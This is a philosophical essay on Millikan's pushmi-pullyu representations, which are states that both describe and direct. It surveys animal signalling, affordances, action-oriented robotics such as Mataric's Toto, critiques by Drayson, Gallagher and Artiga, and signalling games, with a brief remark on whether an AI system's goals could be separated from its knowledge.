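# Representations that describe and direct at once: why they persist in complex minds, and whether AI systems will keep them

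## What does it mean for one state to describe and direct at once?

Philosophers usually sort the states that explain action into beliefs, which register how things are, and desires, which set what should happen. A person acts when the two combine. For example, she goes to the shop because she wants milk and believes the shop sells it. Some inner states do not fit this scheme. A *fused state* both describes a situation and directs a response to it, and no separable part of it does either job alone. The best-known name for such states, "pushmi-pullyu representations", comes from Ruth Millikan's 1995 paper of that title and refers to the two-headed animal in Hugh Lofting's Doctor Dolittle stories. A representation here is anything, inside a head or outside it, that stands for some state of affairs and can fail to match it, including percepts, birdcalls and sentences.

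### The shopper and the detective

Discussions of this subject usually begin with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. Suppose "butter" is on the list and the man buys margarine. He has made a mistake in his shopping, and changing the list to "margarine" would not correct it. But if the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the record is wrong and the detective should change it.

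Millikan retells this with a single list, which someone might use either as a shopping list or as an inventory of what is already in the bag. The shorter version shows that which kind of list it is depends only on its use, not on its wording.

This difference is called *direction of fit*. A descriptive representation is meant to match the world, while a directive one is meant to make the world match it. Statements and beliefs are the standard descriptive cases, and commands and desires are the standard directive ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives thanking someone and "Hooray for Arsenal!" as examples of utterances that seem to have no direction of fit. Millikan proposes that some representations have both directions.

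According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, the belief-and-desire reading dates from John Searle's work in 1975, while Anscombe's own passage was about knowing what happens by recording it and knowing it by intentionally doing it. The later reading has also been hard to make precise. In 1994 Michael Smith tried to define the two directions by what each state tends to do. On his account, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when its holder has a perception with the content that not-*p*, whereas a desire that *p* tends to remain and disposes its holder to bring *p* about.

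Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reply with counterexamples. An experienced driver sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road but still believes that the road is dry. Requiring that the driver take the perception to be accurate would make the definition of belief circular, because taking it to be accurate is already a belief. A fair-weather fan wants the 49ers to win until they start losing, then stops wanting it, so the desire responds to evidence much as a belief should. If a test based on how states react to contrary evidence misclassifies ordinary beliefs and desires, it will not help much with states that are supposed to be both. Millikan instead asks what each representation is for.

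### What a representation is for

The *proper function* of a thing is the effect that earlier things of its kind had that explains why the kind still exists. A thing can have a proper function even if it fails at it most of the time. The eyeblink reflex, for example, goes off uselessly many times for each speck of dirt it keeps out.

Millikan needs that room for failure because a theory of representation has to explain how a representation can be wrong. Proper functions also don't have to come from genes. Words and grammatical forms have them because speakers keep copying the forms that have worked on hearers. Millikan's *The Language–Thought Partnership* adds that learned behaviours have functions only indirectly related to the genes behind the ability to learn them.

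She then defines the two kinds of representation in different ways. A representation is directive when it has a proper function of guiding the mechanisms that use it to produce its satisfaction condition, the state of affairs that would fulfil it. Blueprints are directive, and so are desires, even though most desires may go unfulfilled and some, such as the desire to square the circle, cannot be fulfilled. For desires to have this function, it is enough that the systems that make and act on them have survived because desires sometimes led to their own fulfilment.

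A representation is descriptive, on the other hand, because its user's success depends on a certain condition. In Millikan's example, a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet might help its owner to stay dry, or to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. For the belief to do either of these different jobs properly, its truth condition must hold, which is that there is an umbrella in the closet.

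The directive definition concerns what a representation brings about, and the descriptive one concerns what must already be the case for its users to do their jobs properly. One representation can meet both definitions. Millikan also denies that a representation has any content apart from the attitude or mood it comes in. On her view, the same signal can carry two different contents, one as a description and one as a directive.

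### The hen's food call

Her main example is the call a hen gives when she finds food. The chicks hear the call, run to the spot and eat. Over many generations, this sequence has fed chicks often enough to keep hens calling and chicks responding.

By these definitions, the hen's call is directive because its proper function is to bring chicks to the food. Its directive content is something like "come here now and eat". The call is also descriptive, with a content something like "here's food now", because the chicks' run feeds them only if there is food where the hen is calling. Either content can fail without the other. The call is false if the hen calls over bare ground, and it is true but unfulfilled if there is grain and the chicks stay where they are.

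Millikan assumes that, inside the chick, the hen's call connects directly with action, without the chick forming a belief that there is food over there, retrieving a desire to eat, and concluding that it should go. The place of the call varies with the place of the food, and the chick's path varies with the place of the call, so the chick goes where the hen finds food. The information about where the food is can't be separated from the motivation to go there at any point in this process.

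This assumption simplifies how real chickens behave. The review *Influences of Maternal Care on Chicken Welfare* (Edgar, Held and colleagues, 2016) reports that a hen's ordinary clucking attracts chicks immediately, while her food call attracts only chicks that have already pecked at and swallowed food. The response therefore depends partly on experience. This does little to weaken Millikan's case, since a learned link can be as direct as an innate one.

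Adult hens fit this account less well. *Chicken talk*, in Science News Explores, describes how Chris Evans of Macquarie University in Sydney tested whether the food call merely triggers a pecking reflex. Before playing recorded calls, the researchers let some of the hens find three kernels of corn, too few to fill them up. Hens that had found no corn searched the ground when they heard the call, but hens that had just found some did not. Finding corn made no difference to how they responded to a control call with similar acoustics. The call seems to give an adult hen information, which has no effect on her if she already has it. That is closer to description than a bare trigger would be, but it doesn't show that she has a separate belief and desire, and it leaves open what happens in a chick a few days old. Millikan's chick is probably best taken as a simplified example that shows what a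 fused state would be, even if few living animals are quite so simple.

Fused states also need not be crude. The honeybee's dance indicates both where nectar is and where to fly, and Millikan cites evidence that bees have an inner map on which the dance leads them to mark the nectar's position. She argues that the mark could still be fused, provided that the bee only ever uses it to fly there and collect nectar. By this standard, whether a state is fused depends on how many uses it has, so even an elaborate map can be full of fused marks. Millikan adds in a footnote that a bee ignores a dance that places nectar where the bee has previously found a large body of water. This complicates the picture slightly, because something else the bee has stored can evidently block the response.

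### Why a lone belief does nothing

Millikan thinks that fused states come before separate beliefs and desires, rather than being made by joining the two. Her reason has to do with *practical inference*, which is reasoning from what is the case and what is wanted to an action.

The belief that there is an umbrella in the closet does not, by itself, favour any action over any other. Someone who wants to stay dry will fetch the umbrella, and someone who enjoys walking in the rain will leave it where it is. A desire to stay dry does not favour any action by itself either, because it contains nothing about where to find an umbrella or whether there is one. Pure beliefs and pure desires are useful only to a creature that already has the machinery for practical inference, which combines them. A fused state does not need that machinery, just a reliable link between a signal and a response. This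 is the sense in which Millikan calls it more primitive than a belief joined to a desire, a view she repeated in *A theory of representation to complement TEC* (2001).

The extra machinery lets a creature with pure beliefs store facts it has no present use for, and a creature with pure desires keep a goal it does not yet know how to reach. Millikan considers both abilities clearly more advanced and expects that they evolved later, because organisms often grow more complex by turning one multipurpose structure into several specialised ones.

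This argument is persuasive about which states came first, but it shows much less about which ones remain. Many early arrangements disappear once something more flexible evolves, and fused states might have done the same. Millikan covers the gap with a rule of thumb: if a fused state could serve some purpose at least as well as a separate belief and desire, our first hypothesis should be that a fused state still serves it. She suspects that human intentions and our unreflective grasp of social roles are examples. The rule is a sensible default, but evidence about actual minds could overturn it. Critics have also argued that her definitions turn every representation into a fused one.

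### The split design

A satellite navigation system has the opposite arrangement. It keeps three things separate: a road map with typical driving times, a destination, and a procedure that searches the map for a good route. The driver can enter a new destination without changing the map. When a bridge opens, the manufacturer can update the map without changing anyone's destination. A programmer could replace the search procedure with a faster one without changing either.

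In general terms, the map is a *world model*, which is stored information used to predict what follows from each action, whatever the goal. The destination is a *goal*, which specifies the outcomes to bring about. (A goal can also be graded, with a score for every possible outcome.) The search procedure is a *planner*, which uses the world model to find actions whose predicted results meet the goal. In a *split design*, these are separate parts, and each can be replaced without changing the others. This is the old scheme of belief, desire and practical inference, put in engineering terms.

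A *policy* is a rule that maps situations, and sometimes a stated goal as well, to actions. The chick's policy is to run to wherever the call comes from. The navigation system's policy gives the next turn for any position and destination. Either design can therefore have a policy, but the two respond differently when circumstances change. Suppose food on the ground begins to attract rats, so that chicks would do better to keep away from it. A chick with a separate belief about where the food is could use that belief to stay clear. Millikan's chick has no such separate belief, so it would keep running towards the rats until it acquired a new response to the call.

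If an AI system keeps its goals separate from its knowledge, an engineer could in principle find the part that holds the goals, read it, and replace the goals while leaving the knowledge intact. There may be no such part in a system guided by states that both describe and direct, and an attempt to change what that system pursues may also disturb what it represents as true.

A mind can use both fused states and separate ones. A single creature might plan its journeys with a map and a destination, and catch a falling cup with a fused state. This leaves open how much of a mind's behavior fused states guide, and whether that share shrinks, perhaps to nothing, as minds become more capable.

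Millikan's later work might seem to favour the first answer. *The Origin of Declarative Thought* (Millikan, 2025) proposes that mice learn only how to do things, guided by past experience and the possibilities for action they perceive, while humans also know *that* certain things are so, and may have been the first creatures to think this way. *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'The Origin of Declarative Thought'*, by the philosopher Alison Springle, draws on an earlier essay of Millikan's to explain that humans can notice contradictions among their representations of distant facts and correct them before acting, and that they collect "dead facts" that have no practical use in view.

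Springle doubts that this clearly separates humans from other animals. Other animals explore new surroundings and learn where to find things they may never need, and even dead facts have a use within human inquiry. Millikan writes in *Reply to Alison Springle* that she is no longer sure of any argument that declarative thought requires language to come before it or along with it.

Even if only humans have purely descriptive thought, it doesn't follow that they lost the ability, shared with mice, to form states that describe and direct at once, or that they use it any less when they reach for a cup or take their place in a queue. Likewise, a machine that can state facts and discuss goals in fluent sentences might still choose its actions using states that never separate facts from goals.

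## What are affordances and action-oriented representations?

In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), published sixteen years before Millikan's paper on pushmi-pullyu representations, the psychologist James Gibson argued that animals perceive their surroundings in terms of what they can do there. He called these possibilities *affordances*. A thin twig affords perching to a sparrow but not to a crow, and a doorstep affords stepping up to an adult but not to a baby. An affordance depends on the creature's body and skills as well as on the situation, but not on what the creature wants. The doorstep affords stepping up even to an adult who has no reason to go indoors.

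### Which stairs look climbable?

In 1984, William Warren measured one affordance by varying the height of stair risers, the vertical part of each step, and asking people which stairs they could climb. The online summary *Climbability* puts the dividing line at 88 percent of a person's leg length, which Warren calculated by subtracting sitting height from standing height. Someone with 75-centimetre legs would therefore accept risers of up to 66 centimetres, and someone with 95-centimetre legs up to about 84, so they would correctly give different answers about a 75-centimetre riser.

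A biomechanical model of climbing predicted where this line would fall. Warren also measured the energy people spent climbing, and from this he could predict which risers they preferred when judging by eye. For older adults, later researchers had to add leg strength and flexibility to the model.

So people seem to judge stairs relative to the length of their own legs. But they were only judging whether they could climb the stairs, which describes how the stairs relate to their legs and can be true or false like any other description. The result doesn't show that seeing a climbable stair also directs anyone to climb it.

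In *What is action-oriented perception?*, the philosopher Zoe Drayson distinguishes weaker and stronger readings of the claim that we perceive affordances. On the weakest reading, perception presents actions the perceiver can perform. A stronger reading adds that perception invites some of these actions, and on the strongest, it demands one. Warren's judgments support only the weakest reading, but a fused state has to direct a response, so it requires a stronger one.

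Gibson himself rejected inner representations. He thought the light that reaches a moving animal already carries enough information about its surroundings, and the animal only has to pick that information up. Millikan keeps the idea of affordances but holds that animals represent them. When the layout of a room changes, she argues, the perceiver's inner state changes with it, and movements guided by that state succeed only if the state matches the layout. This makes the state descriptive. Changes in the layout also affect where the perceiver could walk and from what angle she could grasp a cup, so the state represents possible movements too. Representing a possible movement would be pointless if the perceiver never went on to make it, so part of the state's function is to lead to that movement, which makes the state directive as well.

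The last step is the weak one. A belief that there is an umbrella in the closet would also be pointless if nobody ever acted on it, yet Millikan does not count that belief as directive. Her best answer is probably that the belief has many uses and isn't tied to any particular action, whereas the percept of a gap between two chairs specifies one movement and helps to produce it. That seems right for a percept that is guiding someone across a room, but it is much less convincing for a judgment about whether stairs can be climbed when nobody is about to climb them.

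Gibson meant his account to cover all perception, in people and other animals. Millikan's argument supports a narrower conclusion, since a person can see a path in a way that both describes it and directs action while also holding ordinary beliefs about where it leads.

### A robot whose map was its controller

The philosopher Andy Clark arrived at much the same idea from robotics. In *Being There* (1997) he described *action-oriented representations*, inner states that encode the world in terms of what a creature can do in it. Clark, as quoted by Drayson, says they "simultaneously describe aspects of the world and prescribe possible actions". He contrasts them with inner states that need further processing before they can drive behaviour. Mandik notes in *Action-Oriented Representation* (2005) that this makes them the same as Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations.

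One of Clark's examples is Toto, a mobile robot that Maja Mataric programmed at MIT. Toto had a ring of sonar sensors and a compass, and it wandered around offices building a map that it could later use to return to places. *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (Mataric, 1990) describes three layers of control.

The bottom layer was a set of reflex-like rules, such as turning away from anything too close. Together these rules made Toto follow the edges of walls and furniture, although none of them was a rule for following walls. The middle layer picked out landmarks from how the robot was moving. If Toto kept travelling in one direction, steady short sonar readings on its right indicated a wall there, and short readings on both sides indicated a corridor.

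The top layer was the map. It consisted of many small identical programs, or nodes, running in parallel. When Toto met a new landmark, an unused node stored the landmark's type, compass bearing, approximate length and rough position. It then linked to the node for the neighbouring landmark. As Toto moved on, every node compared its contents with what the landmark detector was registering, and the one that matched became active, marking where the robot was. Because all the nodes made the comparison at once, locating the robot took no longer on a large map than on a small one.

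To send Toto somewhere, another part of the control system excited the node for the destination. That node passed a signal to its neighbours, which passed it on to theirs, and the signal carried a running total of the distance. Suppose Toto was in a corridor and the destination was a wall near the lift. The signal might reach the corridor's node from the north with a total of 12 metres and from the south with 20. The corridor's node would then steer the robot north. When Toto reached the next landmark, that landmark's node became active and the signals arriving there determined the next heading, so the robot never held a list of turns.

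Unlike a satellite navigation system, Toto had no separate procedure for searching its map, because the nodes that stored the landmarks also passed on signals, compared distances and set the heading. Mataric (1992), in *Integration of representation into goal-driven behavior-based robots*, describes the design as removing the distinction between the map and the control program. A book chapter of the same title reports over 40 trials of the physical robot in two months in a cluttered office, with a marker on its base tracing its path across the tiles.

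However, Toto is not such a good example of a fused state. Its map and planner were inseparable, but its goal was separate from both. The control system could change the goal by exciting a different node, without changing anything the map stored about the building. A node for a corridor described the corridor but did not direct the robot anywhere until a signal arrived. The honeybee's mark for nectar, at least as Millikan imagines it, is different because the bee has only one use for it.

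A sceptic could add that passing signals from node to node is just a search for the shortest path, and that an ordinary program could run the same search over a stored table. A robot running that program would take the same routes as Toto, but the two would differ in which parts an engineer could replace. Toto is a fairly mild case of combining description with direction, because changing how it plans would mean rebuilding its map, while changing where it goes would be easy.

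Clark allows that complex minds may also contain other kinds of representation, and that a creature with many open-ended uses for the same information may do better to store it in a form that favours no particular action. In his later work on prediction, however, he gives a larger role to states that guide action.

### Special-purpose states and copied commands

Michael Wheeler's version in *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005) is stricter. His action-oriented representations are special-purpose links between perception and action, each fitted to a particular behaviour, and their content is relative to the creature that has them. The creature represents an obstacle as something ahead and slightly to the left, to steer around now, rather than as a chair at a certain point in the room. Toto's nodes would not qualify, since they stored compass bearings and rough positions that could serve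 any journey. Wheeler thinks action-oriented representations explain the fluent activity that fills most of a person's day, such as walking through a crowd or making tea. He does not extend this explanation to detached reflection, such as working out next month's budget.

Pete Mandik arrives at action-oriented representations differently, starting from cases where people can't perceive the world without information about their own movements. Paul Bach-y-Rita developed a device that turned images from a head-mounted video camera into a pattern of touches on the wearer's back or abdomen. With practice, blind users could recognise faces and objects. When somebody else turned up the zoom, one wearer ducked because objects seemed to rush closer. Only people who had controlled the camera during training reacted like this. People who had received the touches passively never reported perceiving objects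 out in front of them.

The information about movement could come from muscle feedback or from an *efference copy*, a copy of the command that the brain sends to the muscles. Mandik built a small LEGO robot called Tanky Jr. to compare the two. It had a single light sensor, which it swung to one side and then the other before turning towards the brighter side. In one version, touch sensors registered when each swing was complete. In the other, Mandik removed the touch sensors, and the program used its record of the commands it had issued. Both versions were equally good at reaching a spot of light on the floor.

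Mandik got less encouraging results when he evolved neural networks for simulated creatures that had to find food with one scanning sensor. He gave some creatures muscle feedback, some an efference copy and some neither. Those with the extra information did not consistently outperform those with the food sensor alone. Mandik suspects they needed a memory, which Tanky Jr. had, to compare a reading on the left with an earlier one on the right.

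In people, efference copies seem to keep the visual scene steady while the eyes jump. Pressing gently on the side of an eye makes the scene appear to move, because the eye moves without the usual command. When a drug paralyses the eye muscles, people who try to look sideways see the scene shift, although their eyes have not moved.

Mandik concludes that a state can get its content from what it has the function of causing, as well as from what it has the function of being caused by. A command to swing a sensor left can therefore represent something as being to the left, just as a sensory signal can, and a copy of the command inherits that content. He calls a representation action-oriented if its content is at least partly imperative. This definition is broader than Clark's because it includes a bare motor command even if it describes nothing.

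There is good evidence that perception uses copied commands, but it is more doubtful that the copies keep their imperative content. If a clerk files a copy of an officer's order, the copy is a record, and nobody has to carry out the order again. An efference copy seems very similar, because the original command moves the eye while the copy gives the visual system information about the movement. Describing and directing would then be done by two separate signals.

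Mandik's claim about human minds is modest. He argues that action sometimes contributes to the content of people's conscious perception, and he accepts that many representations of space hardly involve movement. This claim is separate from the neural evidence for closer ties between perceiving and acting.

### Does guiding action give a state directive content?

Drayson mainly aims to show that people use "action-oriented" for many different claims. One is that perception evolved to guide action, and another is that perception and action share some of their machinery. A third, about content, is that perception presents things as edible or climbable. A fourth, about experience, is that some things feel as if they call for a response. A fifth, held by some philosophers, is that nothing could perceive unless it could act.

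None of these claims follows from another. Mirror neurons, for example, fire both when a monkey handles food and when it watches someone else do so, which suggests that perceiving and acting share some mechanisms. But Cecilia Heyes has argued that these neurons are a by-product of general associative learning. If she is right, the shared mechanisms are not evidence about what perception evolved to do. Similarly, a robot whose sensors drive its motors directly is evidence that such a design works, but not that human perception works that way.

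Drayson then objects that Clark and Wheeler argue that certain inner states are closely linked to movement, but only assume that the content of those states is about action. Her objection relies on the difference between a representation's *vehicle*, the physical or functional state that has the causal effects, and its *content*, what it represents. As with Anscombe's shopping list, people can agree that something is a representation and still disagree about whether it is a description or an instruction.

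Whatever supports one half of Clark and Wheeler's view seems to make the other half unnecessary. Suppose a mountain looks climbable to a hiker in the morning and unclimbable in the evening. If two different vehicles represent the mountain, and only one of them is linked to climbing, that link explains the difference. The content can be the same plain mountain both times, without climbability in it. But if the hiker perceives climbability itself, the content explains the difference, and there is no longer any reason to sort vehicles by their links to action, or perhaps, as Gibson thought, to believe in inner representations at all.

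This is a good objection to assuming that the two halves go together, but as Drayson acknowledges, it leaves room for an argument that they do. Millikan's theory provides one. On her account, a state's function determines its content. If a vehicle exists because its links to movement have led hikers up mountains, then its satisfaction condition is getting the hiker up the mountain. That is more than a way of representing the same plain mountain, because the state is fulfilled only if the hiker reaches the top, and she may not. So the link to action gives the state its directive content, and the two halves no longer compete.

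The reply works only for people who accept that functions determine content, and many philosophers don't. Even for those who do, a close link to movement is not enough, because the link must also have helped to keep that kind of state in existence. Drayson's argument therefore only slightly weakens the case for fused states as Millikan defines them, but it means that nobody can establish their content just by tracing how they connect to movement.

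She therefore leaves the question open for complex minds. She points to a well-known hypothesis that human vision has two pathways, one that directly guides reaching and grasping and another that supplies conscious thought. If this is even roughly right, evolution could have favoured both perception for action and perception for reasoning in the same animal.

### Are these states representations at all?

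Shaun Gallagher raises a more basic objection in *Are Minimal Representations Still Representations?* (2008). On the usual view, a representation can stand in for something absent, so a creature must be able to use it apart from the situation it represents. Someone running to catch a ball anticipates where it will be, but that anticipation is part of the running and depends at every moment on the ball in view. If she later imagines the catch, she may be using a representation, but she is no longer catching the ball. In Gallagher's view, the states that guide skilled action are therefore not representations, because they cannot be separated from the action and its situation. He explains the catch through the body, the ball and the constant adjustment between them, without appealing to internal representations.

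Some robots support his view. Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built in the same MIT laboratory as Toto, wandered around looking for drinks cans, picked one up and brought it back to where it had started. Its behaviours sent no messages to one another, and it stored nothing for longer than three seconds. When the wheels stopped turning in front of a can, the arm began to reach. The distance between Herbert's fingers determined which rules it followed at doorways, so it followed a different set on the way home, when it was holding a can. Holding the can made it behave as if it remembered its errand. Explaining all this doesn't seem to require any mention of representations.

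Toto, by contrast, could head for a landmark on the other side of the building, out of range of all its sensors. To do this, it needed an internal state that stood in for the landmark, and that state would have been wrong if someone had since moved the furniture. The people with paralysed eye muscles are a harder case for Gallagher, because their states were closely tied to an attempted movement and were still mistaken. The scene appeared to shift when it had not. A state that can be wrong in this way meets the minimal standard for a representation.

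Gallagher could reject that standard as too low, and his objection exposes a tension. If a creature can use a state away from the situation that produced it, it can often use that state for several purposes, which makes the state less likely to direct any particular response. Toto's nodes are the most clearly representational states considered here, but they are also among the least fused. The ball-catcher's anticipation is more fused but less clearly representational. Many fused states in people plausibly fall somewhere between the two, but examples from robots can't establish whether they do.

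Gallagher's view would change our picture of complex minds less than it might seem. It removes representations from skilled action but leaves them in memory and imagination. If he is right, the ball-catcher still has no separate belief and desire guiding each step, but she has no fused state guiding it either.

In *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, Paweł Gładziejewski accepts that representations guide action but denies that this is what makes them representations. He points out that cars exist to carry people over long distances, but it doesn't follow that anything that does so is a car.

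Gładziejewski criticises, among others, a theory by Michael Anderson and Gregg Rosenberg, on which a state represents a thing if a creature standardly uses the state to guide its actions towards that thing. His example is a very simple creature that approaches food and mates and avoids predators. A component inside it has two states, one that makes it approach and one that makes it retreat. By Anderson and Rosenberg's definition, the first state represents food when the creature uses it to approach food. But the component looks a lot like a switch, and calling the state a representation explains nothing more. This objection applies a test from William Ramsey, who holds that anyone who posits a representation must show that it does a recognisably representational job. Gładziejewski therefore wants a second requirement, that the state also correspond to what it represents.

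Mark Bickhard, another of his targets, replies that an animal cannot step outside its own states to check whether one of them corresponds to the world, because the check would produce another state that needed checking in turn. But it can notice when an action fails. A bacterium does well to keep swimming when it is moving up a sugar gradient and to tumble when moving down one, and for Bickhard each action presupposes the conditions under which it succeeds. If the action fails, the presupposition was false, and an animal that can detect the failure can learn from it.

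Animals may well discover their mistakes this way. But this doesn't eliminate correspondence, since the obvious reason the action failed is that conditions were not as the state presupposed.

A better reply is that fused states already meet the requirement. The chick's response to the hen's call depends on a correspondence between where the call comes from and where the food is, and Millikan defines descriptive content in terms of such correspondences. Toto's map goes further, because the links between its nodes matched the arrangement of landmarks in the building. So Gładziejewski's requirement is mainly a problem for theories that define representation by guidance alone.

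If the correspondence has to be rich enough to rule out the approach-or-retreat switch, it may also rule out Millikan's simplest cases, including some reflexes that she might count as fused states. This matters little for the study of complex minds, because the honeybee's dance still qualifies, as do human percepts that vary in detail with the layout of a room.

Bickhard makes the most ambitious claim about such minds, that even representations of lasting objects and abstract entities are built on basic ones that indicate possible actions. But this claim is about how sophisticated representations arise, and it doesn't show that they still direct anything. A child might learn about the number seven by counting blocks, and years later know that seven is prime without any inclination to act.

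## How can one tell a fused state from a belief paired with a desire?

A ground squirrel hears an alarm call and runs to its burrow. It may have a single, fused state that both registers the danger and sends it running, or it may have combined a belief that a hawk is near with a standing desire to stay alive. The squirrel's behavior is the same in both cases, so anyone who says its state is fused has to explain what else would differ. Some philosophers doubt that Millikan's theory can explain this, because her definitions might make every representation fused.

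### Does Millikan's theory make everything fused?

The philosopher Marc Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that it does. He describes every representation as standing between a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which responds to it. When a beaver notices danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers take cover. The slap is the representation. The producer is whatever in the first beaver causes the slap, and the consumer is whatever in the others responds to it. His argument has four premises:

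1. A state is a representation only if it stands between a producer and a consumer whose functions fit together.
2. For any such state, (a) some condition explains why the consumer's responses have succeeded in the past, and (b) the state is supposed to make the consumer produce some effect.
3. A state that meets (a) describes that condition.
4. A state that meets (b) directs that effect.

It follows that every representation must both describe and direct. The beaver's tail slap describes danger, because hiding helped beavers only when there was danger, and it directs them to hide. The argument doesn't depend on beavers being simple. A person's belief that there is an umbrella in the closet is also formed by some systems and used by others, so it would be fused too.

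Millikan can't easily accept this, because she holds that people have pure beliefs and pure desires. Her view also attracted philosophers partly because it seemed to explain how purely directive states evolved from fused ones, as describing and directing became separate jobs. If the two jobs can never be separated, that explanation fails. Artiga points out that a simpler theory, on which basic representations only describe, would then do just as well. He leaves open whether philosophers should give up fused states or revise the theory around them.

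The obvious reply, which Millikan and David Papineau have both made in some form, is that a state stops directing once it is no longer tied to any particular behaviour. Artiga answers by describing a different colony of beavers. On hearing a slap, some hide, some run, some go to attack the predator, some guard the burrow, and some stop to think. The slap still means danger, because all these responses helped only when a predator was near. But to work out that meaning, we had to identify a definite set of responses that the slap is supposed to produce, so premise 4 still applies.

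This answer seems too quick, because an instruction to hide, run, attack, guard the burrow or think it over rules out very little. A beaver that receives it needs something else, such as a goal, to choose among the options. Artiga allows that such a flexible state may have much less definite directive content than a state with one response. If so, his argument shows at most that an umbrella belief has a little directive content, and the belief still differs greatly from the hen's food call.

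Millikan has replied that the argument misunderstands her position and leaves out central features of her theory that conflict with its conclusion. Her original definitions are already narrower than Artiga's premises. For Millikan, a directive representation has to *guide* its user, and a descriptive one has to *adapt* its user to the condition it describes. The umbrella belief contributes to many actions but does not specify any of them. The order "Close the door!" succeeds only if there is an open door, so by premise 3 it describes the door as open. But the order does not fit the hearer's movements to where the door is, and she has to look for herself. The hen's call both guides its hearers and adapts them to the condition it describes. "Guide" and "adapt" are not very precise, but they seem to block the inference that a representation directs an action because it contributes to it.

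One can also defend fused states without Millikan's theory. Mussels clump together when the water carries traces of a predator, and they presumably do this without reasoning. Something in them has to adjust their behaviour to changing surroundings without inference, and fused states are a natural way to explain how. If a theory of content can't accommodate such states, that is a reason to change the theory. But this defence works best for creatures that can't reason at all. It gives little support to fused states in complex animal signalling or human thought, and it suggests that they are borderline representations even in mussels.

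### Can the creature use the description alone?

A more useful test starts from Millikan's claim that a fused state is not just a description and an instruction joined by "and". Someone who accepts "It is raining and the shop is shut" can infer "It is raining", a step logicians call simplification, and use that to decide whether to take in the washing. If a creature can likewise isolate the descriptive part of a state and use it for something else, the state was a conjunction, not a fused state.

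If the squirrel can detach "there is a hawk nearby" from its alarm state, combine it with its knowledge of where its young are, and conclude that they are in danger, then the original state was a belief joined to an instruction. If the squirrel can only run, the state is fused. A state is also not fused if the creature assembled it from a description and an instruction it already had separately. A fused state can still take part in reasoning as a single unit. For example, the squirrel might learn to expect company in the burrow whenever it has the urge to run there.

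This *separability criterion* partly meets Artiga's demand that anyone who wants to restrict directive content to basic representations must find an objective property that sets them apart and explains why their content differs. Whether a creature can use a description on its own is objective. It also bears on content, because a description that can combine with any goal isn't tied to any particular action.

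The criterion concerns what the creature itself can do with the information. A neuroscientist might be able to read the hawk's position from the squirrel's brain, but this would show only that the brain contains the information, not that the squirrel can use it for anything except running.

Some cases are still hard to classify. Millikan mentions a suggestion by the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod that imagining an action uses some of the same brain machinery as performing it, with the connections to the muscles inhibited. Suppose someone imagines reaching for a high shelf to judge whether she needs a stool. The state that would normally guide her arm now informs a decision, and her arm stays still. By the separability criterion the state is not fused, although nearly the same state may directly guide her reach a moment later. Whether a state is fused may therefore depend partly on what the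 rest of the mind can do with it.

### When is a signal a statement or a command?

Signalling games make some of these distinctions exact. David Lewis introduced them in 1969 to explain how signals could acquire meaning by convention. The simplest version has two possible situations, two signals and two acts. A sender sees the situation and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each gets 1 point if the act suits the situation and 0 otherwise. If the situations are equally likely and the sender always sends the same signal, they average half a point each. If they settle on a code, they each get 1 point every time.

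Once the sender and receiver in a signalling game have a code, each signal matches exactly one situation and one act, so nothing in the game favours calling it a statement rather than a command. Michael Franke's *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) says such signals seem to be hybrids of the two, and notes that Lewis had already seen this. They look very much like Millikan's fused signals.

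Lewis suggested distinguishing statements from commands by who has to deliberate. If the receiver must work out what to do, the signal is indicative (a statement). If the sender must work it out and the receiver just acts, the signal is imperative (a command). If either description fits, it is neutral. Simon Huttegger built this into a game in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, where "deliberation" covers any processing of information that leads to an output. The payoffs below are Huttegger's, with predators added for illustration. When a hawk is diving, the receiver should get into a bush without deliberating. When a leopard is still far off, the sender should just report it and let the receiver choose a suitable tree.

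| | Receiver deliberates, then hides | Receiver hides at once | Receiver deliberates, then climbs | Receiver climbs at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk diving, sender deliberates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hawk diving, sender does not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leopard far off, sender deliberates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leopard far off, sender does not | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In a code that always earns the point, the hawk signal is imperative and the leopard signal indicative.

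Some real calls appear to divide along these lines. California ground squirrels have one call that seems to be for hawks and another for predators on the ground. But they sometimes give the "hawk" call when a ground predator is already close, and the "ground" call when a hawk is still far away. Huttegger suggests that the "hawk" call is an imperative for emergencies and the "ground" call an indicative for slower threats. The drumming of Brutus, a chimpanzee in the Taï forest, is an even clearer case of commanding. When he drummed twice on the same tree, his group rested for about an hour. When he drummed on one tree and then another, they set off in the direction between the two.

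Huttegger's game leaves out fused signals, however, because a pair who both act without deliberating get no payoff. Millikan describes the chick as acting this way, and the hen plausibly does too. The game therefore shows how signals could become statements or commands once somebody has to deliberate, but it can't show whether signals that need no deliberation would survive alongside them.

*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) describes Huttegger's game and also one by Kevin Zollman, which instead uses information to distinguish indicative from imperative signals. A signal is indicative if it correlates perfectly with the situation but not with the act, and imperative if the reverse is true. To make this possible, Zollman's game has two receivers who must do different things. For example, a dispatcher might have two drivers, Ann and Ben. Ann should take calls from north of the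 river and Ben should take calls from the south, while the other stays put. If the dispatcher tells both drivers "north", the signal is indicative, because Ann goes and Ben stays. If she tells Ann "go" and Ben "stay", the signals are imperative, because "go" means the same act for either driver but could come with a call from either side.

By Zollman's measure, the signals in Huttegger's game are neither statements nor commands, because each correlates perfectly with both a situation and an act. But the measure depends on averaging over the two drivers. Ann knows which driver she is, so if the dispatcher tells her to go, she can work out that the call came from the north. With only one receiver and one use for each signal, nothing would distinguish a statement from a command. This fits Millikan's view that the bee's mark for nectar is fused only if the bee has a single use for it.

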